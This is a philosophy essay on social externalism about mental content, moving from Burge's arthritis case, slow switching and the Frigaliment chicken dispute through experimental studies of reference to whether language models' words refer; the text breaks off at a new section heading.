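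An intention may not have the kind of content that this discussion assumes. Philosophers usually treat intending to wash the dishes as an attitude to the proposition that one will wash them. Campbell, in *Propositionalism about intention* (2018), argues that they have mostly taken this for granted. She thinks the default view should be that the content is a thing to do, such as washing the dishes, and that anyone who prefers propositions has to argue for them. She makes an exception for cases like intending *someone else* to wash the dishes. Luca Ferrero holds instead that the content is the state of affairs the person is aiming at, in this case the dishes' being clean.

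The views disagree about whether an intention is fulfilled when a proposition comes true, when the person does something, or when the world reaches a certain state. Bert may intend *that he will have his arthritis treated*, or *to have his arthritis treated*, or he may aim at *his arthritis being treated*. The choice makes little difference here, because all three involve arthritis and we still have to ask which ailments count as arthritis.

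Now suppose that Bert and Ernie arrive at their clinics, each intending to have his arthritis treated. Each will probably tell the receptionist that he has come about his arthritis, and later roll up a trouser leg and point at his thigh. The narrow content is enough to predict this, because we need to know only that each man thinks the pain in his thigh belongs to the same disease as the pain in his wrists, not what doctors call arthritis.

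The function alone doesn't tell us what would fulfil the intention, because treating only the joints would fulfil Bert's intention but only part of Ernie's. Someone who knew everything about the man's internal state but not which community he came from could predict his words and movements and still not know what he was asking for. Anyone who has to carry out the request, whether a doctor or an AI assistant, needs to know the function's output as well as the function.

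Whether narrow content is enough to predict what someone will do depends partly on how we describe the action. We can predict from narrow content that Bert will say "I've come about my arthritis". But if we predict that he will ask for *treatment for arthritis*, we have already used the wide content to describe what he does.

Corrections are a harder test. After his doctor corrects him, Bert asks what else might be wrong with his thigh, while Ernie goes home with a prescription. They now behave differently, even in their bodily movements, because their communities use a word differently. So it seems we can't predict behavior in this case without wide content.

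But the two men are still disposed to react to a correction in the same way. We just didn't know what each doctor would say. Similarly, we can't predict whether a man will open his umbrella without knowing whether it will rain, but the rain isn't part of what he intends. So we can use narrow content to predict how Bert will respond to a correction, but we need to know about his community to predict whether he will get one. In practice, anyone predicting Bert's behavior over several weeks must know how people use "arthritis", even if this knowledge is only about what is likely to happen to him.

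Wide content can also make such predictions easier, which is a point in favor of Burge's side. If we know that Bert's belief about arthritis is false, we can guess that he will soon give it up, even if we don't know whether a doctor, a dictionary or a neighbor will correct him. But wide content can't replace narrow content here. If Cappelen and Deutsch's rebel, who refuses to defer to experts, also believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, his belief would have the same wide content as Bert's, but he wouldn't give it up when a doctor corrected him.

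A correction can change what someone does without changing the wide content of their beliefs. Suppose that Paul, home from Paris, has made one appointment for his arthritis and another for his "arthrite". When a friend tells him that the words mean the same, he cancels one. He believed all along that he had arthritis in his ankles, so we couldn't have predicted from a report of that belief that he would make two appointments or cancel one. But we could have told from it that a single course of treatment would fulfill both of his intentions.

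## Which community counts: travelers and a disputed sale of chicken

To carry out Bert's request, a doctor needs to know which of two communities Bert comes from, because one uses "arthritis" only for inflamed joints and the other uses it more widely. The answer is clear if Bert spends his whole life in one place, but people move, and most belong to more than one group whose corrections they would accept.

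### Moving without noticing the difference

Suppose that before any doctor corrects him, Bert moves to a country where people use "arthritis" as they do in Ernie's community. He doesn't know that they use the word differently, and nothing reveals the difference. In his first week, he presumably still thinks about arthritis in the narrower sense. But after twenty years of talking to his new neighbors and relying on his new doctors, it would be odd if the content of his thoughts still depended on usage in the country he left.

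Philosophers call this slow switching. In the standard version, summarized in PhilPapers' *externalism and slow switching*, Oscar unknowingly moves to Twin Earth, and externalists often say that his word "water" gradually comes to apply to the liquid there. Richardson's *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* describes the traveler's concepts as shifting to match those of a new linguistic community, as Bert's do. Externalists disagree about how quickly this happens. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens held that the content of a thought always depends on where the thinker is at the time, while Burge thinks it changes gradually. If Burge is right, then for months or years it may be hard to say which disease Bert is asking his doctor to treat.

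Slow switching also raises a problem about self-knowledge. Bert needs evidence to know what worries his wife, but he doesn't seem to need any to know that he himself is worried about arthritis. Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, calls this kind of self-knowledge "groundless". He also states a principle that seems to threaten it, that reflection can tell someone what they are thinking only if it can also distinguish that thought from every relevant alternative. Bert can't distinguish the two concepts of arthritis by reflection, because he didn't feel the change from one to the other.

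Burge proposed an answer in 1988. When Bert thinks "I am thinking that arthritis is painful", his thought about his own thinking contains the thought it is about. Both thoughts involve the narrower concept before the move and the wider one years later, so he can't be wrong about what he is thinking. Burge wrote that a person knows such a thought "simply by thinking it while exercising second-order, self-ascriptive powers", as quoted in course notes from the University of Notre Dame. The notes compare this with "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it. Burge accepted that someone who had moved without knowing it couldn't compare the two situations and say when their thoughts had changed.

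The comparison with "I am here now" also suggests that this kind of self-knowledge is limited. A lost hiker who says that sentence on the phone is right, but the rescuers still don't know where to look.

Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that Burge hadn't explained genuine knowledge. Suppose Bert moved in 1980, and in 2000 somebody tells him that people in the two countries use "arthritis" differently, without saying how. If we ask him which disease he was thinking about in 1980, he can't say. Boghossian's argument, applied to Bert, goes as follows.

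1. If Bert has forgotten nothing, he still knows in 2000 whatever he knew in 1980.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. In 2000 he doesn't know what he was thinking in 1980.
4. So he didn't know it in 1980 either.

*Deference and Self-Knowledge* quotes Boghossian as calling the link between memory and knowledge a "platitude". One reply, in MIT's *topics in philosophy of mind* (2005), is that a person may lose information without forgetting anything in the ordinary sense. Perhaps Bert lost his by moving away from the people whose usage gave his earlier thoughts their content. Richardson thinks that both the argument and its critics have ignored what scientists know about memory. This seems a fair complaint, since the second premise is about Bert's memory and its only support is a stipulation in the story. Despite the replies, Boghossian still thought nobody had satisfactorily explained how we could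 know our own minds if externalism were true, according to *Content and Justification*, a review of his collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Burge seems right that Bert can't be mistaken when he thinks "I am thinking that arthritis is painful". But this knowledge is so limited that it hardly helps anyone who has to act on his words, and it may not even help Bert reason. Suppose he learned before the move that a certain drug relieves arthritis, and he remembers this twenty years later. He now believes, truly by local usage, that he has arthritis in his thigh, and he concludes that the drug should help. If the old belief has kept its old content, his two premises are about different conditions, and reflection won't reveal this to him. Sorgiovanni argues that on Burge's view slow switching can prevent people from knowing the rational relations between their own thoughts, a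 result he calls troubling.

Other philosophers have worried that externalism would give Bert too much knowledge. If he could tell by reflection alone that he was thinking about arthritis in the narrower sense, and knew from philosophy that he could have such thoughts only among people who use the word that way, he could work out how his neighbors talk without listening to them, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes several replies to arguments of this kind. One is that the deduction may be valid but can't give Bert any new reason to believe its conclusion, because he would already have to take his neighbors' usage for granted to accept the premises. Whichever reply is best, he can't learn by introspection which community he lives in.

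### Chicory and endive

Peter Ludlow pointed out in 1995 that people regularly move between groups that use words differently. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* reports his conclusion that the contents of our thoughts may change without our noticing, and that this slow switching is fairly common. Some externalists reply that we can know our own thoughts without ruling out slow switching, because it doesn't really happen. Ludlow's conclusion counts against that reply, even though no one travels to Twin Earth.

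The MIT course slides use the example of chicory and endive, and refer to Ludlow. In Britain, "chicory" usually means the pale, pointed heads that Americans call endive, while "endive" means the curly leaves that Americans often call chicory. Someone who divides her time between the two countries, and knows only that both are bitter salad vegetables, is in much the same position as Putnam with his elms and beeches, except that here the names really are switched.

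Ludlow is surely right that such moves are common, but it is less clear how often they go unnoticed for long. If an American cook orders chicory from a London greengrocer, she will notice the difference as soon as she opens the box. She is less likely to notice it if she only talks about chicory or wouldn't recognize it. In those cases she also depends most on other people to settle what she is talking about.

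### Questions that both men answer alike

If introspection can't tell Bert which concept he has, asking him may not help much either. Suppose he is back in his own country, where no one has corrected him yet, and he phones a clinic to have his arthritis treated. The receptionist asks whether he means arthritis, and he says yes. He tells her it is mostly in his wrists but is now in his thigh as well. When she asks whether he would call the trouble in his thigh arthritis, he says, "Of course." She knows that doctors there use the word only for joints. She tells him the thigh may be something else and offers to ask the doctor to look at both, and Bert agrees.

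Ernie's call goes the same way up to "Of course", but his receptionist finds nothing odd in that answer and books the appointment. Both men say "yes" to "Do you mean arthritis?", so neither receptionist learns anything by asking it. The question about the thigh is much better, but only because each receptionist can compare the answer with how people around her use the word. The answer itself is the same from both men, whom Burge described as disposed to agree to the same sentences, including "Arthritis can occur in the thigh". A receptionist who took calls from both countries could ask about one part of the body after another and never learn which man was on the line. She would have to ask where he lived or who his doctor was.

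Most callers don't have duplicates, and asking them about a particular case usually works better than asking whether they mean the word they used. If Bert and a neighbor who knows what arthritis is both telephone to have their arthritis treated, both will say that they mean arthritis, but only the neighbor will say no when asked whether it could be in his thigh. A London waiter will learn nothing by asking an American "Do you mean chicory?", but she will probably find out which salad he wants by asking "The pale heads or the curly leaves?"

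It is hard to know which case to ask about. The receptionist asked about the thigh because Bert happened to mention it. If he had only asked for "my arthritis" to be treated, she might not have thought of thighs, and she wouldn't have gone through every ailment that somebody might confuse with arthritis. A waiter who has never heard that Americans use "chicory" differently has no reason to ask about it. So questions can make up for not knowing a person's usage, but choosing good ones takes some knowledge of how usage varies.

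Bert wants somebody to look at his leg, whatever the trouble is called. Her last question also lets her arrange this without settling which concept of arthritis he has.

### The sale of chicken

A dispute in New York shows what can happen when people don't ask, or ask and get an answer that doesn't help. In May 1957 a Swiss company ordered two lots of frozen chicken from a New York company. Each order was for birds of two sizes, and the dispute was over the larger ones, which were to weigh between two and a half and three pounds. When the first shipment arrived in Switzerland, the buyer found that these were old stewing birds, not young ones suitable for broiling and frying. It protested, but the seller shipped more stewing birds under the second contract, and the buyer sued.

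In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp*, Friendly (1960) opened his judgment by saying that the issue was "what is chicken?" The buyer said the word meant a young chicken, while the seller said it meant any chicken that met the contract's specifications on weight and quality.

Dictionaries gave both meanings. The linguist Schane, in *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law*, cites one that defined "chicken" as the common domestic fowl and also as its flesh, especially that of young birds. He notes that the narrower meaning falls within the broader one, whereas the two meanings of "bank" are separate. Young birds would therefore have satisfied the order on either reading. But the seller would have lost money by sending them, because the buyer was paying 33 cents a pound for the larger birds and young ones of that size cost between 35 and 37 cents. The seller had bought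 stewing birds for 30 cents. Friendly thought the buyer could hardly have expected the seller to make a loss on purpose.

The wording of the contract didn't settle the matter either. The buyer argued that the smaller birds had to be young, since old ones don't come in that size, and that the larger ones therefore had to be young too. Friendly was unconvinced, because someone could fill an order for apples of two sizes with two different kinds of apple.

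The two companies had cabled each other mostly in German but had used the English word "chicken", and the buyer next argued that this was deliberate. The German *Huhn* covers both *Brathuhn*, broiling chicken, and *Suppenhuhn*, soup chicken, and the buyer said it had understood "chicken" to cover only the first. But the seller's representative, Ernest Bauer, testified that he had asked the buyer's go-between, a Mr. Stovicek, what kind of chickens were wanted, and Stovicek had answered "any kind of chickens". Bauer then asked in German whether the cable meant *Huhn*, and Stovicek said yes. The buyer replied that Stovicek had no authority to interpret the cable. Friendly answered that the buyer couldn't use its cable to define the contract's terms and then reject the reading given by the man it had entrusted with the cable.

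Bauer's question was good because it asked about kinds of bird instead of repeating the word. If his testimony was accurate, he got a clear answer, though the people in Switzerland may have given a different one.

### What the trade called chicken

The buyer also argued that people in the poultry trade used "chicken" to mean a young chicken, and called three witnesses. One bought poultry in New York for a chain of Swiss cooperatives and said that he would definitely take "chicken" to mean a broiler. Yet he himself wrote "broiler" when he wanted broilers and "fowl" when he wanted older birds. Another witness, who worked for a company that had supplied some of the disputed birds, testified that "chicken" didn't include stewing chicken. But when the seller had asked him for "chickens", he had asked whether it wanted "fowl or frying chickens", and he had supplied fowl. The third, who worked for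 a publisher of market reports, supported the buyer, as did several published price lists, which distinguished "chicken" from "fowl".

Friendly said the buyer's evidence would have been impressive if there had been nothing on the other side. But the operator of a processing plant testified that everything except a goose, a duck or a turkey was a chicken, and that you then had to specify which category you wanted. Two more witnesses used the word broadly. The industry's own statistics put "Young chickens" and "Mature chickens" together under "Total chickens". The Department of Agriculture's regulations listed six classes of chicken, one of which was "Hen or stewing chicken or fowl". The buyer said the trade ignored this definition, but two witnesses contradicted that claim. Since the contract called for Grade A, government-inspected chicken, Friendly saw some force in the argument that it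 used the word as the regulations defined it.

Even a clear trade usage might not have helped the buyer, because the seller had only started in the poultry business in 1957. To hold a newcomer to the usage, the buyer had to prove either that the seller actually knew of it or that it was so widely known that the court could infer the seller's knowledge. For that inference, New York law required a usage so well established and universal that the parties must have had it in mind when they made the contract. The buyer could not prove actual knowledge or a usage that well established.

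The court gave the seller's ignorance much more weight than Burge gives Bert's. Bert had never heard that doctors confine "arthritis" to the joints, but on Burge's view the content of his thoughts still depends on their usage. The two positions are compatible, because it can be unfair to hold a newcomer to a trade usage he doesn't know, even if that usage settles what a word means. So we can't infer a theory of content directly from the law.

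### What a contract requires and what someone had in mind

Friendly dismissed the claim. He found that the seller believed it could fulfill the contracts with stewing birds, and that this belief matched one dictionary meaning, the regulations, some trade usage, the state of the market and what Stovicek had said. The buyer insisted that it had intended to buy young birds. Friendly thought the prices might be evidence against this, but he didn't decide the question, because the buyer had to show that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense and had failed to do so.

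A court in such a case decides what binds the parties, which may not be what either of them had in mind. Friendly quoted the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that a contract depends on whether the parties said the same thing, not on whether they meant the same thing. The result agreed with what the seller had in mind, but Friendly said that this would not have mattered without a matching objective meaning. He decided only that this buyer hadn't proved its case, not that "chicken" includes old birds whenever people in New York use the word.

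Suppose the buyer did intend to get young birds. Then the seller met the terms of the order but didn't fulfill the buyer's intention. The buyer already had a word for the birds it wanted, *Brathuhn*. After learning about American usage, it would presumably have said that it should have written "broilers", rather than deciding that it had wanted stewing birds all along. Bert, by contrast, changed his mind about his disease when his doctor corrected him. So an order can depend on a community's usage even when the intention behind it doesn't.

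Some misunderstandings of this kind don't depend on a community's usage. Schane also discusses *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864 in which a buyer ordered cotton from Bombay, to arrive on a ship called the *Peerless*. Neither party knew that two ships had that name. The buyer expected the cotton on the one leaving in October, and the seller put it on the one leaving in December. If the seller had asked "Do you mean the *Peerless*?", the buyer would have said yes. Asking about the month would have revealed the problem, but even complete knowledge of English usage wouldn't have helped.

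### Whose usage?

The evidence in the chicken dispute makes it hard to say which community's usage should settle the meaning of the order. The buyer was Swiss and wrote in German, but used the English word "chicken". The sellers were New Yorkers new to the poultry trade, and established traders disagreed about the word. Government inspectors had their own definition. All of these people could communicate well enough to do business, and each group's usage had some claim to count.

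Some philosophers and linguists think this problem is quite general. In *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation*, Lassiter (2008) quotes Davidson, who was unimpressed by the claim that words can have a meaning that neither speaker nor hearer knows. Davidson thought such people just don't know what is in some dictionary, or how people with more money or a different education talk, and that calling this the meaning of their words brings an "elitist norm" into the theory of meaning. For him, what matters is whether the speaker and hearer understand each other. When Nora asked her brother for shallots and he brought pearl onions, he understood exactly what she had in mind, so on Davidson's view it is hard to see why greengrocers' usage should matter. In the chicken sale, if the buyer really had young birds in mind, the two sides never understood each other,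 so Davidson's test yields no shared meaning.

The linguist Noam Chomsky has a different reason for doubt. He thinks a science of language should study the knowledge of language in an individual's mind, and that nobody has described a "shared public language" clearly enough to be useful in research. As Lassiter explains, Chomsky suggested that a speaker's own mental entry for a word like "elm" or "beech" might include an instruction to defer to others. That might work for Putnam, who knew he couldn't tell the trees apart, but it doesn't work for Bert, who didn't know he needed to defer to anyone about arthritis until he saw his doctor.

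Lassiter agrees with Chomsky that languages don't have sharp boundaries. From Assam to Afghanistan, people in neighboring villages speak slightly differently but can understand each other, while people from distant parts of the region can't. So we can't define a linguistic community as everyone who can understand each other. There are similar chains of speakers through time. The word "bead" comes from an Old English word for a prayer. People counted their prayers on strings of beads, some listeners took the word to mean the little balls, and the mistake eventually became the correct usage.

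Changes in usage are a problem for the view that a community simply has a usage and individuals get it right or wrong. Suppose Bert tells his wife that he has arthritis in his thigh, and she picks up his use of the word, followed by their children and the whole neighborhood. Bert seems clearly wrong at the start, but if everyone in the country eventually talks as he does, they seem just as clearly right. Lassiter argues that no particular number of people could turn the mistake into correct usage, and that a theory which treats the community as simply given can't explain the change.

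Lassiter still thinks a theory of language should explain why people acknowledge that they have used words wrongly, unlike Chomsky and Davidson, who conclude that correctness is uninteresting. He starts from research showing that people adjust how they talk depending on their listener. They often move closer to the listener's way of speaking to express solidarity, and move away from it to emphasize a difference. Lassiter extends this to meaning. A speaker identifies socially with certain people and is disposed to accept correction from them about certain words. These dispositions pick out the community, and that community's usage determines what the speaker's words mean. So Bert is wrong about "arthritis" even if he never sees a doctor, as long as he would accept a doctor's correction.

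On this view, a person can belong to several communities. Lassiter imagines that the patient accepts what the doctor says but still uses "arthritis" for his thigh pain when talking to his family. He then switches between two dialects, one at home and one at the clinic, and the word has a different meaning in each. A New Zealander who tells a foreign guest that tea will be at 6:30 may mean dinner. Once she sees that the guest expects a hot drink, she will probably say "dinner" instead.

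This gives a more sensible answer about travelers than counting the years since they moved. If Bert still thinks of the doctors back home as the authorities on arthritis, he may keep his old usage for decades. If he wants to fit in and would accept correction from his new neighbors, his usage might soon follow theirs. But he may be willing to accept correction from both. If he were told about the difference, he might say that people use the word one way here and another way there. That would be a reasonable way to talk from then on, but we still wouldn't know what he had meant before. Lassiter accepts that a speaker's chosen community may contain people who use a word differently, and that "correct" and "incorrect" are then too simple. In the poultry trade, for example, a newcomer who was willing to accept correction from anyone in the trade would have got different corrections from different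 people.

Lassiter's proposal is also about the meanings of words, and he doubts that such arguments reveal much about thoughts. He assumes that people have many of their concepts independently of the words for them, so someone who accepts a correction learns which word goes with a concept they already have. This fits the chicken buyer and the New Zealander well. It fits Bert less easily, because he also gives up a belief about his thigh when his doctor corrects him.

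Lassiter's account can still help with the community argument, which is worded as if everyone had exactly one linguistic community. If a person's community is made up of the people whose correction he is willing to accept, it can differ from word to word. Bert may defer to his doctor about "arthritis", to a mechanic about "gasket" and to his family about "tea". Somebody who wanted to know what Bert was asking for would need to know whom he defers to on the word he had just used, and could often ignore the others.

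## What experiments show about relying on other people's usage

On Lassiter's proposal, a person's community depends on whose correction the person would accept, and psychologists can test that. They can also test the intuitions behind the main cases. Putnam found it obvious that his word "elm" applied to elms, and Burge thought it natural to take reports of Bert's beliefs literally. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, say that both philosophers rest their theories on such intuitions, and argue that philosophers who do this can't completely ignore what ordinary speakers think. If half of all English speakers thought Bert had a true belief about some other condition, it would be hard to call Burge's description the natural one.

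### Gödel and the stolen proof

Many of the experiments are about names, and most of those use a story of Kripke's. Suppose the only thing most people have heard about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but he actually stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. Traditional description theories imply that when these people say "Gödel", they mean Schmidt, because he is the one who fits the description they have in mind. Kripke thought they clearly mean Gödel. On his causal-historical view, a name refers to whoever originally received it, and later speakers pick it up from earlier ones. So whom a person is talking about depends on other speakers, much as what Martin means by "elm" does when he orders one.

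Something similar has happened in real life. According to *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020), most people who have heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano think of him only as the inventor of the standard axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind actually invented them, and Peano later published a simplified version.

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, gave students at Rutgers University and the University of Hong Kong four short stories in English. They expected the groups to differ because earlier research suggested that, when classifying things, Westerners pay more attention to causes and East Asians to similarity. In two stories modeled on Kripke's Gödel example, the students had to say whether a speaker was talking about the person who made a discovery or the person who took credit for it.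 Each answer that agreed with Kripke earned one point. The 31 Western students averaged 1.13 points out of 2, and the 41 Chinese students 0.63. The other two stories followed Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah, in which nobody fits the description. On those, the Western students averaged 1.23 and the Chinese students 1.32, which is not a significant difference.

The study became known for the difference between cultures, but the Western students also disagreed among themselves. Their average of 1.13 means that they gave Kripke's answer only slightly more than half the time, which is a problem for anyone who thinks his answer is obvious.

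Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2018 and a mixed one from 2020. In the 2020 study, Islam and Baggio replicated the original difference, but the participants who didn't side with Kripke didn't follow a description theory either. Van Dongen and colleagues combined 13 studies with 4,691 participants. In Gödel stories that kept the original design, Westerners gave Kripke's answer 55% of the time and East Asians 36%. With a clearer question, which asked whom the participants themselves would take the speaker to be talking about, the figures were 66% and 39%. There is probably a difference on average, but results vary a great deal between studies for reasons that the meta-analysis couldn't identify. Across all the stories, it predicts that a new study of Westerners could find anywhere from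 35% to 77% of answers agreeing with Kripke.

The source of the difference is also unclear. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *What is in a name*, tested English- and Chinese-speaking children and adults in the U.S. and China and found the difference already at age seven, so later education can't be the cause. Izumi and colleagues, in *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation*, suspect the wording. Japanese and Chinese nouns have no articles and can be ambiguous where an English phrase isn't. Two experiments that controlled for this suggested that Japanese and English speakers' judgments might not differ. The ambiguity may explain the results of some later studies, but not those of the 2004 study, because the Hong Kong students read their stories in English.

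### The same story about a tool

Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, doubt that these stories measure what a name refers to. The story tells participants that Gödel stole the proof, so participants who say that "Gödel" refers to the thief may just be repeating the story. Or they may now think of Gödel as the man who stole the proof, in which case a description theory predicts the same answer as Kripke's theory.

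To check, Toorman and Haukioja rewrote the stories with invented words for tools and games. Such words plausibly apply to whatever has the right function or rules, regardless of the word's history. In one story, students in Hong Kong learn that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments they have heard about really measure the spectrum of light. If the function settles what a magnometer is, participants should deny that a magnometer can measure the spectrum of light. In the first experiment, 21 of the 23 people who read this story said it could.

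In that experiment, which had 105 British participants, 57% of those who read a tool version of Machery's Gödel story gave the supposedly Kripkean answer, almost the same as the 58% previously reported for the original. But in a second experiment, in which 1,193 British recruits each read one story, 74% gave that answer for the name and 49% for the tool. The difference is substantial, so it probably matters to some participants that "Gödel" is a name. But if a tool word's history has nothing to do with what the word applies to, 49% is still a lot of people to give an answer that supposedly shows the influence of that history. Five online studies with more than 2,000 Mandarin speakers raised the same worry, because participants gave much the same pattern of answers for tool and game words as for names.

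### Robot cats and two senses of "water"

Experiments on words like "cat" and "water", several of which Devitt and Porter review in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), are closer to Putnam's own examples. In 1996 Braisby, Franks and Hampton adapted Twin Earth to common words and found that 58% of answers in one experiment and 76% in another agreed with Kripke and Putnam. Some participants also seemed to contradict themselves by giving the same verdict on a sentence saying that Tibby is a cat though not a mammal and on one saying that she is not a cat but a robot controlled from Mars.

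Perhaps they were using "cat" in two senses. Tobia, Newman and Knobe argue in *Water is and is not H2O* that people use natural kind terms this way generally. People think the liquid on Twin Earth is water in one sense, because it looks and tastes right, but not in another, because its composition is different. Their participants were more likely to go by superficial properties in a legal context and by deep structure in a scientific one. But when Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja offered people the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" in 2009, it accounted for only 17% of responses. These results may be compatible, since someone can accept "it is water" in one context and "it is not water" in another without noticing that the word has two senses.

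Genone and Lombrozo proposed that people combine two kinds of information: the descriptions a person associates with a concept and the concept's causal history. *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012) reports two experiments that extended the research on names to concepts of natural kinds and of kinds that depend on a definition. Both descriptions and causal history affected participants' judgments, with no reliable difference between the two types of concept. Individual participants used both, so the mixed results can't come simply from some people always following descriptions and others always following history.

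Devitt and Porter had hoped a better test would vindicate Kripke and Putnam. They object to asking people what a word refers to, because knowing how to use a word doesn't make someone an authority on theories of reference. They also think that asking whether a sentence is true gives people wording they might not have chosen themselves. So they told participants about medieval biologists who described the "catoblepas", a bull-like animal with scales and poisonous breath. No such animal exists, but the biologists had seen wildebeests and misdescribed them. Participants then had to write their own sentences using the word.

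The results were still mixed, even after follow-up questions about truth. Devitt and Porter concluded that no single theory fits every natural kind word, and that some words probably depend on descriptions, some on causal history, and some on both. They also concluded that experiments like theirs are faulty, because people contradicted themselves, which suggests that they hadn't mastered a word they had just met in a strange story. This is a reasonable suspicion about "catoblepas", but it is less convincing about "cat", because people already knew that word.

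Even a clear result about water would be little evidence for or against social externalism. If people think that composition decides what counts as water, they take the word's meaning to depend on the liquid, not on how other people use the word.

### Who asks an expert, and who listens

In 1990 Barbara Malt studied deference more directly. She described objects that seemed halfway between two categories and asked people how they would settle what to call them. For natural kinds, such as a tree halfway between an oak and a maple, 75% chose to ask an expert. For artifacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63% said "call it whichever you want". This fits Putnam's view that people need experts for elms but not for chairs.

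However, people can ask an expert and then ignore the answer. In *Deference in Categorisation*, Braisby (2001) looked at whether people changed their minds about borderline plants and animals when experts classified them differently. About half did. Many participants consistently followed the experts, while others consistently kept their own classification. Experiments on chemical kinds also found only limited deference to experts, and some deference to people who weren't experts.

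These results do little to undermine Putnam's hypothesis that every community divides linguistic labor for at least some words. They are a bigger problem for the assumption that all speakers defer about all technical words. But borderline cases differ from Bert's, because someone who ignores a botanist about a tree that looks half oak and half maple might still accept that arthritis can't occur in a thigh, since that is in any dictionary.

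People may also fail to notice how much they rely on others. In *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings*, Kominsky and Keil (2014) asked people to estimate how many differences in meaning they knew between similar words, and compared the estimates with how many they could list. In the first two studies, children and adults consistently overestimated their knowledge, and young children did so more. In the third, adults knew that they could get outside help, and this awareness may be related to how much they overestimated. In the fourth, adults judged themselves accurately on another task about language, so general overconfidence is an unlikely explanation.

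This finding suggests that Nora and Bert are fairly ordinary. Nora would probably have said that she knew how a shallot differs from other onions. The finding also counts against treating deference as a deliberate choice, since people who think they already know a word's meaning have no reason to decide to leave it to others. But people who overestimate their knowledge of two words, and can't list the differences between them, may still use both correctly.

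*Knowing How You Know* found that two- and three-year-olds reconsider the meaning of a word if the person who taught it to them turns out to be unreliable. So even toddlers seem to keep track of how they learned a word. However, noticing whether a speaker is accurate is simpler than understanding that botanists know more about elms than other people do.

A further difficulty is that "deferring" can mean several things. De Brabanter and Leclercq distinguish deferring to the community's ordinary usage, to the experts' definition, and to the nature of the thing itself, with experts as the best guide to it. In *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism*, they describe a survey meant to tell these apart. It asks whether people would give up a statement such as "An emu is a bird" if usage, expert opinion or a future discovery contradicted it. The survey was still at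 the pre-test stage, and they planned to add "summer" and "contract".

### What would a test of Bert show?

A search found no experiment on Burge's patient, Bert. In the experiments on reference, participants judge what a word applies to or whether a statement is true, not what would fulfill someone's intention. This gap matters because people might answer the two kinds of question differently. They might agree with Burge that Bert has a false belief about arthritis, but still say that a doctor who cured his leg had done what Bert came for. A good test would have to separate his intention to have *his arthritis* treated from his intention to get rid of the pain.

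If someone ran this test and participants split evenly, Burge's argument would be weaker, and he would need another reason to prefer his description of Bert. But internalists couldn't assume that the other half agreed with them. Some of those participants might think that Bert has no definite belief, or might have taken the question to be about what he was trying to say.

Strong evidence of deference wouldn't settle the matter either. When people change their minds after hearing from a botanist, they may have learned a fact about the tree or decided to use the word differently, and neither shows what they meant before. Cappelen and Deutsch regard the idea that people must defer to share content as a leftover from internalism, so they could keep their view even if half the population ignored experts.

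Externalists can reply that ordinary practice is better evidence than answers to short stories. We constantly ask for things, correct each other and report what other people think, and we may do this well even if we are bad at describing it. A participant who reads about magnometers for a minute has no such practice with the word. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, tested theories of names by having people produce their own sentences, and the results counted decisively against the classical description theories. Toorman and Haukioja's criticism doesn't directly apply to this result, since they copied only the questions about whether a sentence was true.

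The reply is convincing within limits. Suppose a student who has heard only that Peano invented the axioms of arithmetic asks a librarian for a biography of Peano, and she gives him one. When he reads that Dedekind invented the axioms, he may go back for a book about Dedekind, but he won't complain that she misunderstood his request. Such exchanges are so common that a survey alone couldn't show that we have misdescribed them. But an internalist can also explain the librarian's success by saying that the student had always wanted a book about the man other people call Peano. On this explanation, his request depends on other people's usage because of something in his own mind, as in Searle's suggestion about "elm". Observing such exchanges won't tell us whether the explanation is right.

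## Language models trained on a community's words

Suppose Martin asks a chatbot instead of Ines to get him an elm for the gate, and it orders "one elm" from a nursery. Ines got the order right by thinking of elms. Has the chatbot represented what Martin wants just by using his word for it? Chatbots run on language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only on text has never seen a tree. But Martin couldn't pick out an elm either, and we still take him to have asked for one. If he can rely on other people's usage, perhaps a model that learned "elm" from their writing can too.

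### Luke, Peano and the ants

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) defends the possibility that they do with a pair of examples. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who has just read that sentence in an article and knows nothing else about Peano, texts it to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone. Luke has no knowledge of Peano that could explain the difference, but he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

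Suppose that a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. A common objection is that the model received only strings of symbols, whose shapes don't determine what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen agree about the shapes, but they argue that people wrote those strings to talk about things, and that this history may be enough to determine what the model's words are about. The model may be unable to find out what the history is, but Luke doesn't know the history of the name either. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled the matter. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the right way, and models look to them more like Luke than like ants, because models use language in apparently ordinary ways.

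They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If he gradually learned to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", most of us would probably say that he had joined our speech community and could refer to things he had never seen. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that isolation alone rules out reference, but it is less helpful for language models, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out. Someone who thinks that reference depends on wants and intentions can accept that Izzy refers to things and still deny that a model does.

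### A chatbot that has never had a rash

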